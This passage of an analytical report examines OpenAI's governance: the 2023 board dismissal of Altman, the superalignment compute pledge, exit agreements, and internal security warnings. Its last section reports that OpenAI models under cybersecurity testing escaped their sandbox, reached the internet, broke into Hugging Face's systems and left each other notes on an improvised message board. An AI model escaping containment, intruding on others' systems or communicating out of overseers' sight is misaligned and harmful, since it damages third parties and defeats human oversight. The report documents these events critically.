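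The directors also had complaints about money. Toner said publicly in 2024 that Altman had never told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies. At the trial, Altman testified that he had never received any money from the fund. Lopatto and Field (2026) record that he was only temporarily its general partner, the position that gives legal control of a fund. He explained that he was the only executive without equity in OpenAI, and that putting anyone else in the position would have had bad tax consequences.

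That is a good answer to a charge that Altman enriched himself, but the directors' complaint was that he hadn't told them. A board that believes its chief executive has no financial ties to the company's ventures would want to know that he controls one of them, even if the arrangement is innocent.

Zilis was uneasy for a similar reason about a possible deal with Helion, a nuclear energy company that had no official product yet and in which Altman and Brockman had both invested. McCauley testified that directors worried about conflicts of interest that Altman had not disclosed. Altman maintained that he had fully disclosed his conflicts and withdrawn from decisions where appropriate, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Dated disclosure forms would show which account is right.

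### The safety review of GPT-4 Turbo

The most serious allegation for safety oversight concerns the deployment safety board, an internal group that reviewed new models before release. Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need the board's review. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. She had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel.

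Sutskever described the same episode in a memo to the independent directors. The questions at his deposition in October 2025 identify the model as GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced eleven days before the board dismissed Altman. But Sutskever knew about the episode only from Murati. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he concedes that he never spoke to Kwon and did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review or whether Altman had wanted it to, though he says he thought he knew at the time.

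David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid as an expert on nonprofit governance, also testified to the jury about the model. He said that a board could not accept a chief executive releasing a model without a safety review and falsely telling others that it didn't need one, even if the model turned out to be safe. According to Piedmont Exedra, Musk's lawyer had asked him to assume that this had happened, so his testimony is not evidence that it did.

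The allegation therefore rests mainly on Murati. She is a good witness because Altman was speaking to her and she checked what he said. Kwon may still have given Altman a narrow or tentative answer that Altman understood as a broader one. An investigator in 2023 would have asked both men what was said and looked for messages between them. There is no sign that the directors did this before they acted on the memo.

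If Murati is right, Altman misinformed a senior colleague about the lawyers' advice, which would have helped a model avoid review. That would be an integrity violation even if the model was safe, because a review offers little protection if executives can avoid it by misquoting a lawyer.

### A false report about one director to another

In October 2023, Toner published a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. Sutskever thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to do this. He and Altman discussed whether Toner should leave the board, and at one point Sutskever supported the idea.

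*Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that McCauley testified that Altman then lied to another director by saying McCauley intended to remove Toner. McCauley knew her own intentions, but she could not know Altman's exact wording at first hand because he was speaking to someone else.

Misstating one director's views to another does a different kind of harm from not telling the board about a product launch, because directors depend on one another as well as on the chief executive. Westphal and Bednar found that outside directors often underestimate how many colleagues share their doubts. If Altman did what McCauley alleges, he gave the directors false information about their colleagues' opinions. Toner's reasons for dismissing him included "his manipulation of board processes".

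### Sutskever's memo

Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year, and Reuters reports that he had discussed it with Murati "for a long time". He told OpenAI's lawyer that "planning" was the wrong word, because removing Altman wasn't feasible for most of that time. He was waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and he got one after several directors left in quick succession. The research on chief executives' candour does not cover this kind of delay, caused by a board's friendliness with the chief executive.

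In autumn 2023 Sutskever told the independent directors what he thought, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He wrote another memo criticising Brockman. He sent the Altman memo only to the three independent directors, in a disappearing email, because he feared a leak and thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions if he learned of them.

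Sutskever said he was careful, and he believed what he wrote. But most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and he did not check her accounts with the people they concerned. One passage said that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator, the start-up incubator he used to run, for similar behaviour. Sutskever got this from Murati, who was passing on a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, so the directors were reading a third-hand account at best. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. Murati also claimed that the payments company Stripe had essentially fired Brockman. Sutskever said "It didn't occur to me" to ask Brockman about this.

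The memo suggested people for the directors to talk to, including the research leaders Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. Sutskever could not recall any discussion with the other directors about contacting these people. When asked whether relying on second-hand knowledge had been a mistake, he called such knowledge "an invitation for further investigation", but nobody seems to have investigated further.

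Some of the evidence came from his own experience. He said Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, another leading researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run, which his memo called lying. When OpenAI's lawyer asked whether he had seen it as lying, his own lawyer objected before he answered.

Murati complained that Altman would say one thing to one person "and completely the opposite to another person", and that he told people what they wanted to hear. A manager can do this to get his way by deceit, or because he hates arguments and hopes the contradiction will resolve itself. Researchers would call the first an integrity violation and might call the second a weakness in skill. A board can't safely rely on either kind of manager, because it usually wants to hear that things are going well.

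Sutskever estimated his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026), and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. He therefore had reason to avoid damaging the company, yet he stood by the memo in court. He also had reason to play down the quality of the evidence, but his admissions on that point were so specific that they are hard to dismiss.

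### The dismissal and the staff revolt

The board announced that it had dismissed Altman after "a deliberative review process" because he had not been consistently candid, "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities". Altman testified that the directors had told him only that he was not consistently candid and that they would not explain why. He warned them that announcing the dismissal in a blog post would cause chaos, and they replied that it was too late to stop.

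The directors had removed Brockman from the board but not from his job, and he quit in protest. They made Murati interim chief executive. She had given Sutskever most of his evidence, but she wanted Altman to stay in charge and pressed the directors to justify themselves more fully, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She testified that the board had not followed "a process that could be trusted" and that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart".

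Over the weekend the directors discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever did not know whether Toner had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her. He opposed the idea and recalled the other directors as "a lot more supportive". The talks ended almost at once because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

At another meeting, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that it would be consistent with the mission. That view is defensible, since a nonprofit that exists to make AI benefit humanity might sometimes do better to close than to carry on, but saying so to executives who feared losing their company can't have helped. Sutskever could imagine agreeing with Toner in extreme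 circumstances, but he did not think these were extreme enough.

McCauley said directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup". Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, announced that it had hired both men. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 800 employees signed a letter calling for the board to resign and Altman to return, according to Good Morning America.

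Some people signed the letter for reasons other than trust in Altman, so it is weaker evidence of that trust than it looks. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Sutskever signed to keep the company from being destroyed. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety, told the jury she had signed only because she feared that OpenAI's staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Similarly, people in the cooperation games resumed working with a partner who had cheated them while still rating that partner as less trustworthy. Nobody knows how many of the other signatories had reasons like Campbell's. Many probably did trust Altman, and many had shares in a company that seemed about to collapse.

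On 21 November the board agreed to rehire him.

### What the WilmerHale review found

Altman did not get his board seat back at first. The new board consisted of Bret Taylor, a technology executive, as chair; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo. Taylor and Summers formed a special committee, which hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024, OpenAI published a few paragraphs summarizing the review.

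WilmerHale found that "a breakdown in trust" between the old board and Altman had led to his dismissal. It found that the directors had not acted out of concern about the safety or security of OpenAI's products, the pace of development, the company's finances, or what it had told investors, customers and partners. The directors had acted quickly, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns. They had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company.

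Both sides can find support in the summary. WilmerHale concluded that the announcement of 17 November "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". Read strictly, this establishes that the directors gave their real reasons, but not that Altman had lacked candour. The firm also found that the board had acted within its broad discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Together, the findings leave open whether the board was right to dismiss him, since a board may dismiss a chief executive for many things that don't oblige it to.

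WilmerHale ruled out product safety as a reason for Altman's firing, even though the memo had a section about the deployment safety board. The directors probably did not think GPT-4 Turbo was dangerous but objected to what Altman had allegedly said about its review. For a board that oversees safety mainly by asking the chief executive, a concern about his honesty differs little from a concern about safety.

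Outsiders cannot check how WilmerHale weighed the evidence, because OpenAI published only the summary. Zilis testified that her biggest worry about the aftermath was that the firm had not told the public what really happened. The special committee was also in an awkward position, because it was reviewing Altman's dismissal for a board that had already brought him back. However, Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers, although he felt too far removed from the review to judge its integrity.

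After the review, the board expressed "full confidence" in Altman and Brockman, and Altman rejoined it along with three new outside directors. It also tightened its conflict-of-interest policy, set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline and created a committee on OpenAI's mission and strategy. The policy and hotline address two of the old board's complaints by covering undisclosed interests and letting staff report concerns without going through executives. None of these changes would have ensured that executives told the board about ChatGPT before its release.

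### Altman's testimony and the verdict

Altman testified on 12 May 2026. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said, according to California Insider, adding that he felt badly "for the misunderstandings". He would not agree that the directors had dismissed him for lying, and attributed the dismissal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. Steven Molo, Musk's lead lawyer, asked whether he always told the truth. Altman said he typically did but had occasionally lied, the Daily Journal reports. When Molo listed the former colleagues who had testified that Altman misled them, Altman said he disagreed with them.

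In the terms used by trust researchers, Altman denied an integrity violation and came close to admitting a competence violation. The job applicant in the tax-return experiments did best when people believed she had made a mistake and she apologised for it. Altman's regret was vaguer than her apology, because misunderstandings can be anyone's fault. His testimony is weak evidence either way, since an honest executive who communicated badly would say much the same as a dishonest one with good legal advice.

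Taylor also testified, and the part DW reports was about a takeover offer from a consortium led by Musk's AI company. Taylor had addressed trust more directly in March 2024, when he told reporters that WilmerHale had found "a significant breakdown in trust between the prior board, and Sam and Greg", according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*.

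On 18 May, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their role was advisory, but OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed his claims. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, but the judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the date the three-year time limit ran out was a question of fact, and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer.

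The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, according to Fortune (2026). It also did not rule on the claim that Microsoft had helped, or on OpenAI's defence that Musk had himself behaved improperly, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The jury was never asked to decide whether Altman had lied to his board. Even a verdict for Musk might not have settled that question, because a company can abandon a charitable purpose without misleading its board.

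### A dishonest executive or an inexperienced board

Toner testified that the board dismissed Altman over "a pattern of behavior" involving his honesty, candour and resistance to oversight, rather than any single act. McCauley said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", and had heard that other people at OpenAI were copying his behaviour. A pattern can justify distrust even when each incident has an innocent explanation, because the more incidents there are, the less likely it is that all the innocent explanations are true.

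That argument depends on the incidents being independent of one another. Several of those in the memo came from Murati, and if she misread Altman's character, she may have misread him in all of them. The directors' own experiences depend less on her.

| Episode | Evidence that Altman misled people | Reason for doubt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT's launch | Toner and Zilis both say the board had no notice | He may not have thought a research preview needed the board's attention |
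| The Startup Fund | Toner says he did not tell the board he owned it | He says the role was temporary and paid him nothing |
| GPT-4 Turbo's safety review | Murati says he misreported the lawyers' advice | He may have misunderstood Kwon |
| McCauley's view of Toner | McCauley denies the intention he reported | She did not hear him report it |
| The running of the company | Sutskever says Altman told him and Pachocki conflicting things | Altman may have been avoiding an argument |

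The other reading is that an inexperienced and poorly informed board misjudged both Altman and its own position. Sutskever said the process was "rushed" because the board was inexperienced "in board matters". He had rarely dealt with Toner or McCauley before autumn 2023 and found it hard to assess how well they knew OpenAI's operations. He had expected employees not to feel strongly either way about the dismissal. A board that knew the company better would surely have foreseen some of their anger.

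These readings are largely compatible, since one concerns what Altman did and the other how the board responded. Altman may have been partly responsible for the board's ignorance, since directors who learn about a major product from Twitter will also struggle to learn how loyal the staff are to the chief executive. But he had no part in the decision not to call Kwon, McGrew or Ryder. Even Sutskever, who saw the staff every day, misjudged their reaction.

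The evidence shows that Altman did not keep the board well informed, and several people who worked closely with him said under oath that they had come to think him dishonest. Two of them had strong reasons to stay on good terms with OpenAI or had wanted him to keep his job. Whether he deliberately deceived the directors remains unproven. The failings in the board's process are better established, because WilmerHale, Murati and Sutskever all described them, even though Sutskever had voted for the decision he was criticising.

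An outside inquiry before the vote would have helped, whichever reading is true. It could have cleared Altman of some accusations or given the directors stronger evidence than screenshots to show staff.

### The board's own candour

The directors announced that they had dismissed Altman for a lack of candour, but would not explain to the public, the staff or Altman himself what he had done. The announcement was also not fully candid, because it described "a deliberative review process", whereas WilmerHale found that the board had hurried and had not conducted a full inquiry.

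In the experiments on reticence, people tended to keep believing an accusation that nobody answered. The directors were soon accused of staging a coup, and employees heard this from Altman's side and almost nothing from the board in reply. The experiments don't fit this case perfectly, because the board was also an accuser, and no study described here tested an accuser who withholds evidence. If anything, silence probably looks worse from an accuser, since people usually expect accusers to have evidence and be willing to produce it.

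The directors may have had good reasons to say little. Their evidence came largely from Murati, and publishing the screenshots would have exposed her while she was trying to hold the company together. One section of Sutskever's memo alleged that she had already faced "subtle retaliation" for giving feedback on Altman. Detailed charges might also have led to a lawsuit. Secrecy before the vote is even easier to defend, because a board that suspects its chief executive can hardly rely on his help to investigate him.

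None of this required the directors to say so little after the dismissal. WilmerHale's list of things that had not caused it exposed no one, and the directors could have published a similar list on the first day. They could have told staff that Altman had not given them advance notice of ChatGPT, which many employees already knew. They could also have appointed an outside law firm at once and promised to publish its conclusions. Murati's request for a fuller justification suggests that a better explanation might have kept at least some senior staff on the board's side, or given the board more time. It might not have saved the decision, because Microsoft had offered Altman and Brockman jobs, and employees worried about their own jobs and shares might have wanted Altman back whatever he had done.

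### A new board in place of repaired trust

Siemens and Severn Trent Water replaced the leaders who had been in charge during the deception, while the overseers stayed. OpenAI did the reverse, as Altman made his return conditional on the old board leaving and a new one taking over that was "stable" and "would work with me". Molo suggested to him that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had also had a say in vetting the new directors.

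Toner and McCauley resigned. Sutskever lost his board seat, then left the company in 2024. Taylor and Summers had not taken part in the dispute, so when they declared their confidence in Altman, they were extending trust for the first time. They had some basis for it because they had read WilmerHale's findings, while the old directors had acted without any such review. But their confidence doesn't show whether an executive can regain the trust of an overseer who believes he has lied.

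D'Angelo is the one possible exception. He voted to dismiss Altman, stayed on the board and joined its unanimous conclusion in March 2024 that Altman was the right leader. The review may have changed his mind about Altman's honesty. Or, after nearly the whole staff threatened to follow Altman, he may have decided that OpenAI couldn't function without him. His vote is consistent with either explanation. Sutskever also backed Altman's return, but in 2026 he confirmed that he had written the memo's charge of lying.

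Altman did little of what, in the experiments, helped to repair trust. He was off the board for less than four months, which was at most a small penance, and he didn't choose it. The new conflict-of-interest policy places a modest but binding constraint on him. Murati testified that after he came back, he still put off difficult decisions and still told people what they wanted to hear. She was describing how he treated his executives, and may not have known whether he had become more open with directors.

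In the Adams and Ferreira model, chief executives share more information with boards they expect to be friendly, so a board chosen partly because it would work with Altman may hear about more launches than the old one did. Campbell worried about how the new directors would interpret that information, because they lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those who had left. The separate safety committee, which Kolter chairs, has since added expertise that the March 2024 board did not have.

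The new directors have also seen what happened when the old board dismissed Altman. OpenAI's board always had the formal power to dismiss the chief executive, and WilmerHale confirmed that it had acted within its powers, but the combined opposition of the staff, the executives and the main investor forced it to reverse the decision within five days. Any later board that loses trust in Altman would need evidence good enough to persuade at least some of those people, and would have to gather most of it from employees who report to him.

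## OpenAI's promise of computing power and its exit agreements, 2023 to 2024

In July 2023, four months before the board dismissed Altman, OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It publicly pledged a fifth of its computing power to the problem. Researchers need many specialised chips to train and test models, so without computing power they can't run their more ambitious experiments.

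The team lasted less than a year. In May 2024, in the week its two leaders left, journalists revealed that OpenAI had also been making departing employees promise not to criticise it, or risk losing equity they had already earned.

### What OpenAI promised

Sutskever and Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, led the team and wrote the announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). In it, OpenAI committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence. Leike said on Twitter that this was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

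The pledge did not specify how the 20% would be spread over the four years. It could have meant 20% in each year, 5% a year, or a percent or two for three years and the bulk in the fourth. OpenAI pledged the computing power to the problem rather than to the team, and expected many teams to contribute. Because the pledge covered only computing power secured by July 2023, it would become a smaller share of the total as OpenAI bought more chips.

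### What the team received

Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that, according to six people familiar with the team's work, the team never got close to 20% of OpenAI's July 2023 computing power. It got a much smaller share of the company's quarterly computing budget, and senior executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Murati was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn.

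In an April 2026 New Yorker article quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported that four people who had worked on or closely with the team put its share of the company's computing power at 1–2%. One researcher said most of that was on the oldest chips. The researchers believed OpenAI was saving better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. Some of these people may also have spoken to Kahn, so the two reports may not be independent.

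The two reports also measure different things, because Kahn's sources compared the team's share with the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. If OpenAI's computing power had doubled by the time the team got 2% of it, that share would equal 4% of the July 2023 amount. This would be far too little if the promise meant 20% a year, slightly too little if it meant 5% a year, and more than enough if it meant a slow start with most of the computing power coming in the fourth year.

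OpenAI could therefore argue that it hadn't yet broken its promise when the team closed. But according to The New Yorker, when Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. If executives had planned to deliver most of the computing power later, she would presumably have told him to wait.

Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the problem had existed from the start. Both accounts may be true, but in either case researchers can't rely much on a promise that depends on one executive's influence.

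### The departures

OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week. Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Goldman (2024) reported that he ended by urging OpenAI's staff to change the culture. OpenAI disbanded Leike's team of about 25 people and reassigned the remaining members.

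At least six other safety researchers had left in the preceding months. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, said he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI", meaning AI as capable as a person in all areas.

Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and wrote that safety work had to "match the stakes of each new model". They described relying more on testing models in development than on theories about how to make future ones safe. That position is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI had promised the computing power.

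### A careless promise or an insincere one

Failing to keep the pledge was a competence violation if OpenAI's leaders meant it but never worked out what it would require, and an integrity violation if they never intended to provide the computing power. In the first case, Leike and Sutskever would share some of the blame, since they wrote the announcement and left the terms vague. Leike told The New Yorker that the pledge was "a pretty effective retention tool", but a sincere promise would also have helped to keep researchers.

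Murati's reported remark is the best evidence that the pledge was insincere, though she may have meant that it looked unrealistic in hindsight. OpenAI's budgets from July 2023 would help settle the question. The New Yorker estimated the pledge was potentially worth more than $1 billion, and executives who meant to spend that much would normally have put it in a budget.

Leike's main complaint was that OpenAI was putting products ahead of safety. He could have seen this as an integrity violation even if executives had done it openly.

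On either reading, OpenAI's leaders were not candid enough. They had made the pledge in public, and researchers may have joined because of it, but the public learned about the shortfall from journalists. A more useful promise would have set a quarterly amount of computing power and required someone independent of the research budget to report to the board on whether the team had received it.

### How the exit agreements worked

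OpenAI paid its employees partly in units, a form of equity. The units normally vested over four years, after which employees thought of them as earned pay. Because OpenAI was a private company, employees could sell their units only through tender offers, which were sales that OpenAI organised or approved.

OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) governed a company that held the equity. It required anyone who left to sign a general release of legal claims within 60 days, "in form and substance acceptable to the Company". Those who didn't sign lost all their units, including vested ones. OpenAI also decided who could take part in a tender offer.

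Besides covering legal claims, the release that OpenAI (2024) gave departing employees made them promise not to disparage the company in a way likely to harm its reputation. They also had to keep the terms secret from everyone except their lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family. In return, they kept the units they had already earned, but OpenAI could take back their equity if they broke these promises.

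The form expired after seven days, although the equity agreement allowed 60. When one employee asked for two more weeks, an OpenAI representative warned that not signing "could impact your equity". When another refused the first version and sought legal advice, OpenAI told him he would be shut out of future tender offers unless he signed. Kokotajlo also refused to sign, which put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk, according to AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers.

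The secrecy clause made the ban on criticism more harmful because former employees who agreed to the ban also agreed not to reveal it. A recruit or journalist who noticed that former employees rarely criticised OpenAI might have taken that as a good sign.

### Who had signed the documents

Vox broke the story on 17 May 2024, reporting that the agreement barred people from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and that even acknowledging that the agreement existed violated it, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*.

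Altman apologised the next day. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that the provision should never have been in its documents. He added that "this is on me" and that "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

Four days later, Vox published documents that executives had signed.

| Document | Effect on a departing employee | OpenAI executive named on it |
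| --- | --- | --- |
| Equity agreement, April 2023 | Loses all units without a signed release | Sam Altman, chief executive |
| Separation letter, 2024 | Learns that keeping vested units requires a release | Diane Yoon, vice president of people, and Jason Kwon, general counsel |
| General release, 2024 | Promises silence, or risks losing the equity | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer |

Gizmodo concluded that the documents suggested Altman had known. They show that he signed an agreement allowing OpenAI to cancel vested equity, the provision he apologised for. But the agreement is long, and chief executives often sign such documents without reading every clause. Its sections on leaving require only a release of legal claims and do not mention criticism. Altman could therefore have known about the threat to equity without knowing that lawyers had added a ban on criticism to the release.

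The documents are stronger evidence against the executives who ran the process. The short separation letter stated the condition plainly above Yoon's and Kwon's names. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier, and he took the blame for not catching it sooner. He was apologizing for a competence violation, which is hard to reconcile with a letter that bore his name.

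Altman's part could therefore be a competence violation, if he signed what his lawyers gave him without understanding it, or an integrity violation, if he understood it and later denied it. The company's conduct looks much more like an integrity violation, because OpenAI's staff told people who hesitated that their equity was at stake, which is unlikely to have been an accident.

### What the apology repaired and what the new terms repaired

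Altman admitted that he had been careless but denied knowing about the disputed exit terms. In the tax-return experiments, applicants caught in a false denial did badly. The documents didn't prove that Altman's denial was false, but they gave staff a good reason to doubt it. On 22 May he, Kwon and Lightcap answered employees' questions at a weekly meeting, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). Nobody appears to have published a measure of how far this restored trust.

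The next day, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed, and released them from the ban on criticism unless it bound both sides. It also removed the ban from its standard exit paperwork. Kwon apologised for "the distress this has caused great people who have worked hard for us", as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported.

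Former employees could benefit from these changes even if they thought Altman was lying, because OpenAI's written assurance about their equity let them criticise the company with much less risk. The apology could only change what people thought of him. It had also left OpenAI free to stop critics from selling their vested equity while keeping its promise never to cancel it.

The new terms had gaps too. A spokesperson said OpenAI didn't expect to change its practice of letting former employees sell at the same price, which is weaker than a promise. The release also didn't make clear whether people could mention the old agreement. In *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a former employee describes getting the release and still feeling unable to reveal it. The human resources department gave them permission when they asked, but they might otherwise have hesitated to tell anyone.

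OpenAI changed its exit agreements only after journalists had exposed them, so staff had less reason to see the changes as signs of repentance. The executives don't seem to have accepted any personal penance either. Still, the company gave up its power to punish critics, and former employees gained a freedom to criticize it that another apology couldn't have given them.

### The open letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter called Right to Warn. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, according to Whistleblower Network News. They argued that AI companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight and knew things about risk that outsiders did not. They also argued that ordinary whistleblower laws gave employees too little protection, because those laws focus on illegal acts and many AI risks were not yet regulated.

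The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles:

- no agreements that ban criticism over risks, and no retaliation through vested pay
- a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- a culture in which staff can raise concerns openly, including in public, while protecting trade secrets
- no retaliation against people who share confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

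OpenAI's new exit terms partly met the first principle. The fourth is the most contentious, because employees would have to judge for themselves when the other channels had failed. An executive who feared that confidential test results might reach the press could show them to fewer researchers, which would make oversight worse. The signatories partly addressed this problem by agreeing that people should first use an adequate anonymous process, once one existed. William Saunders, one of the signatories, wrote in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* that people should be able to get concerns addressed without having to trust the company to handle them by itself.

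All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously, less than two weeks after the company changed its exit terms. The new terms protect people who have left, but current employees can still lose a job or a promotion.

### The complaint to the securities regulator

Anonymous whistleblowers had also filed complaints with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in June 2024, according to The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*. The SEC regulates how companies treat investors and has rules against agreements that discourage people from reporting to it. On 1 July, the whistleblowers wrote to the SEC's chair to ask for swift enforcement, ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reported.

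KKC's press release about the complaint, *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), alleged that OpenAI's contracts blocked employees from raising concerns with federal regulators. The published exit release doesn't fully support that, because it explicitly allowed people to give information to government agencies. But it made them waive any money they might receive for doing so. The SEC pays rewards for some tips, so the waiver removed one reason to report. The complaint also covered other agreements, which may have been stricter.

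Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to OpenAI that its agreements might be stifling disclosures to regulators. The whistleblowers' lawyer said the SEC had responded to the complaint, but the agency doesn't appear to have announced an investigation or a penalty.

### The promises and teams by late 2026

By August 2024, nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on AGI safety had left, according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024). Other teams took over the superalignment researchers' work. The Preparedness team lasted longer, though its status was in dispute by August 2026. OpenAI kept testing new models, as Altman and Brockman had said it would, and scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra because of the results. Such tests can show that a model is unsafe, but the superalignment team had been researching how to make far more capable models safe.

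Altman gave few details about what would replace that work. He told The New Yorker that OpenAI would still "run safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", as Tech Brew reported in April 2026.

The computing pledge covers four years, ending in July 2027. A fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023 is probably a small part of what it has now, so the company could in principle still keep its promise through alignment work in other teams. It doesn't seem to have published figures that would let outsiders check.

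OpenAI's changes to its exit agreements held up better than its pledge of computing power, but they did little to settle what current employees could say. In October 2026, after the company dismissed three safety researchers, Nolan (2026) concluded in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone still decided what the public learned about their safety incidents.

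## Warnings inside OpenAI before the July 2026 Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test got out of their isolated test environment and onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not work out that its own models were responsible until 20 July, a week after the intrusion. But before the breach, two OpenAI employees had told executives that monitoring was poor, a team had noticed odd behaviour in late May, and security alerts had gone off on 27 June and 5 July.

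These signals reached different levels of the company. A better reporting channel might help if staff never pass a warning on, but it won't help if executives hear the warning and go ahead anyway.

### The warning that reached executives

On 29 September, The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the breach. They worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, either to gauge their capabilities or to keep them secure. According to the report, which also ran in Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures as a result.

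Reporters saw the messages in which the employees raised their concerns, so the warning is well established. The claim that nothing changed afterwards comes from the employees, who spoke anonymously, and being proved right may have affected how they remember it. The exact date of the exchange and the names of the executives aren't public.

A longer version in Chinese, 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), adds that staff had raised similar concerns for months and that OpenAI either ignored them or acted too slowly. Employees said that Brockman and Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, made many of the everyday security decisions, and that Altman was not deeply involved. This does not establish that Brockman or Stuckey answered the emails. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, replied that the company took safety concerns seriously and had internal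 channels for reporting them, but recognised that it needed to move faster. Having such channels does not answer this complaint, because the two employees had already reached the executives.

The same article describes how Stuckey responded when researchers at the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI in July that they had found a way into its systems. In a Slack channel he shared with them, he disparaged the lengths they had gone to. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. One irritable message is weak evidence of how he treats staff, but an employee who saw it might have hesitated to bring him a problem.

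AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, cites five people who said that staff had also taken security concerns to top leaders and directors, and that the internal warnings began before ChatGPT's release in 2022. Some staff concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. The employees mainly feared that outsiders could steal OpenAI's technology, so the report doesn't show that directors knew about poor monitoring of models in tests. OpenAI said that it invested heavily in security and that its recent actions showed the programme was working. One source said that it had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August.

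### The signals of May, June and July

The evidence on the other three signals comes from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. In late May, agents (models working through tasks on their own) reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to block access. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent do this and also use an improvised message board, where agents meant to work separately left each other notes.

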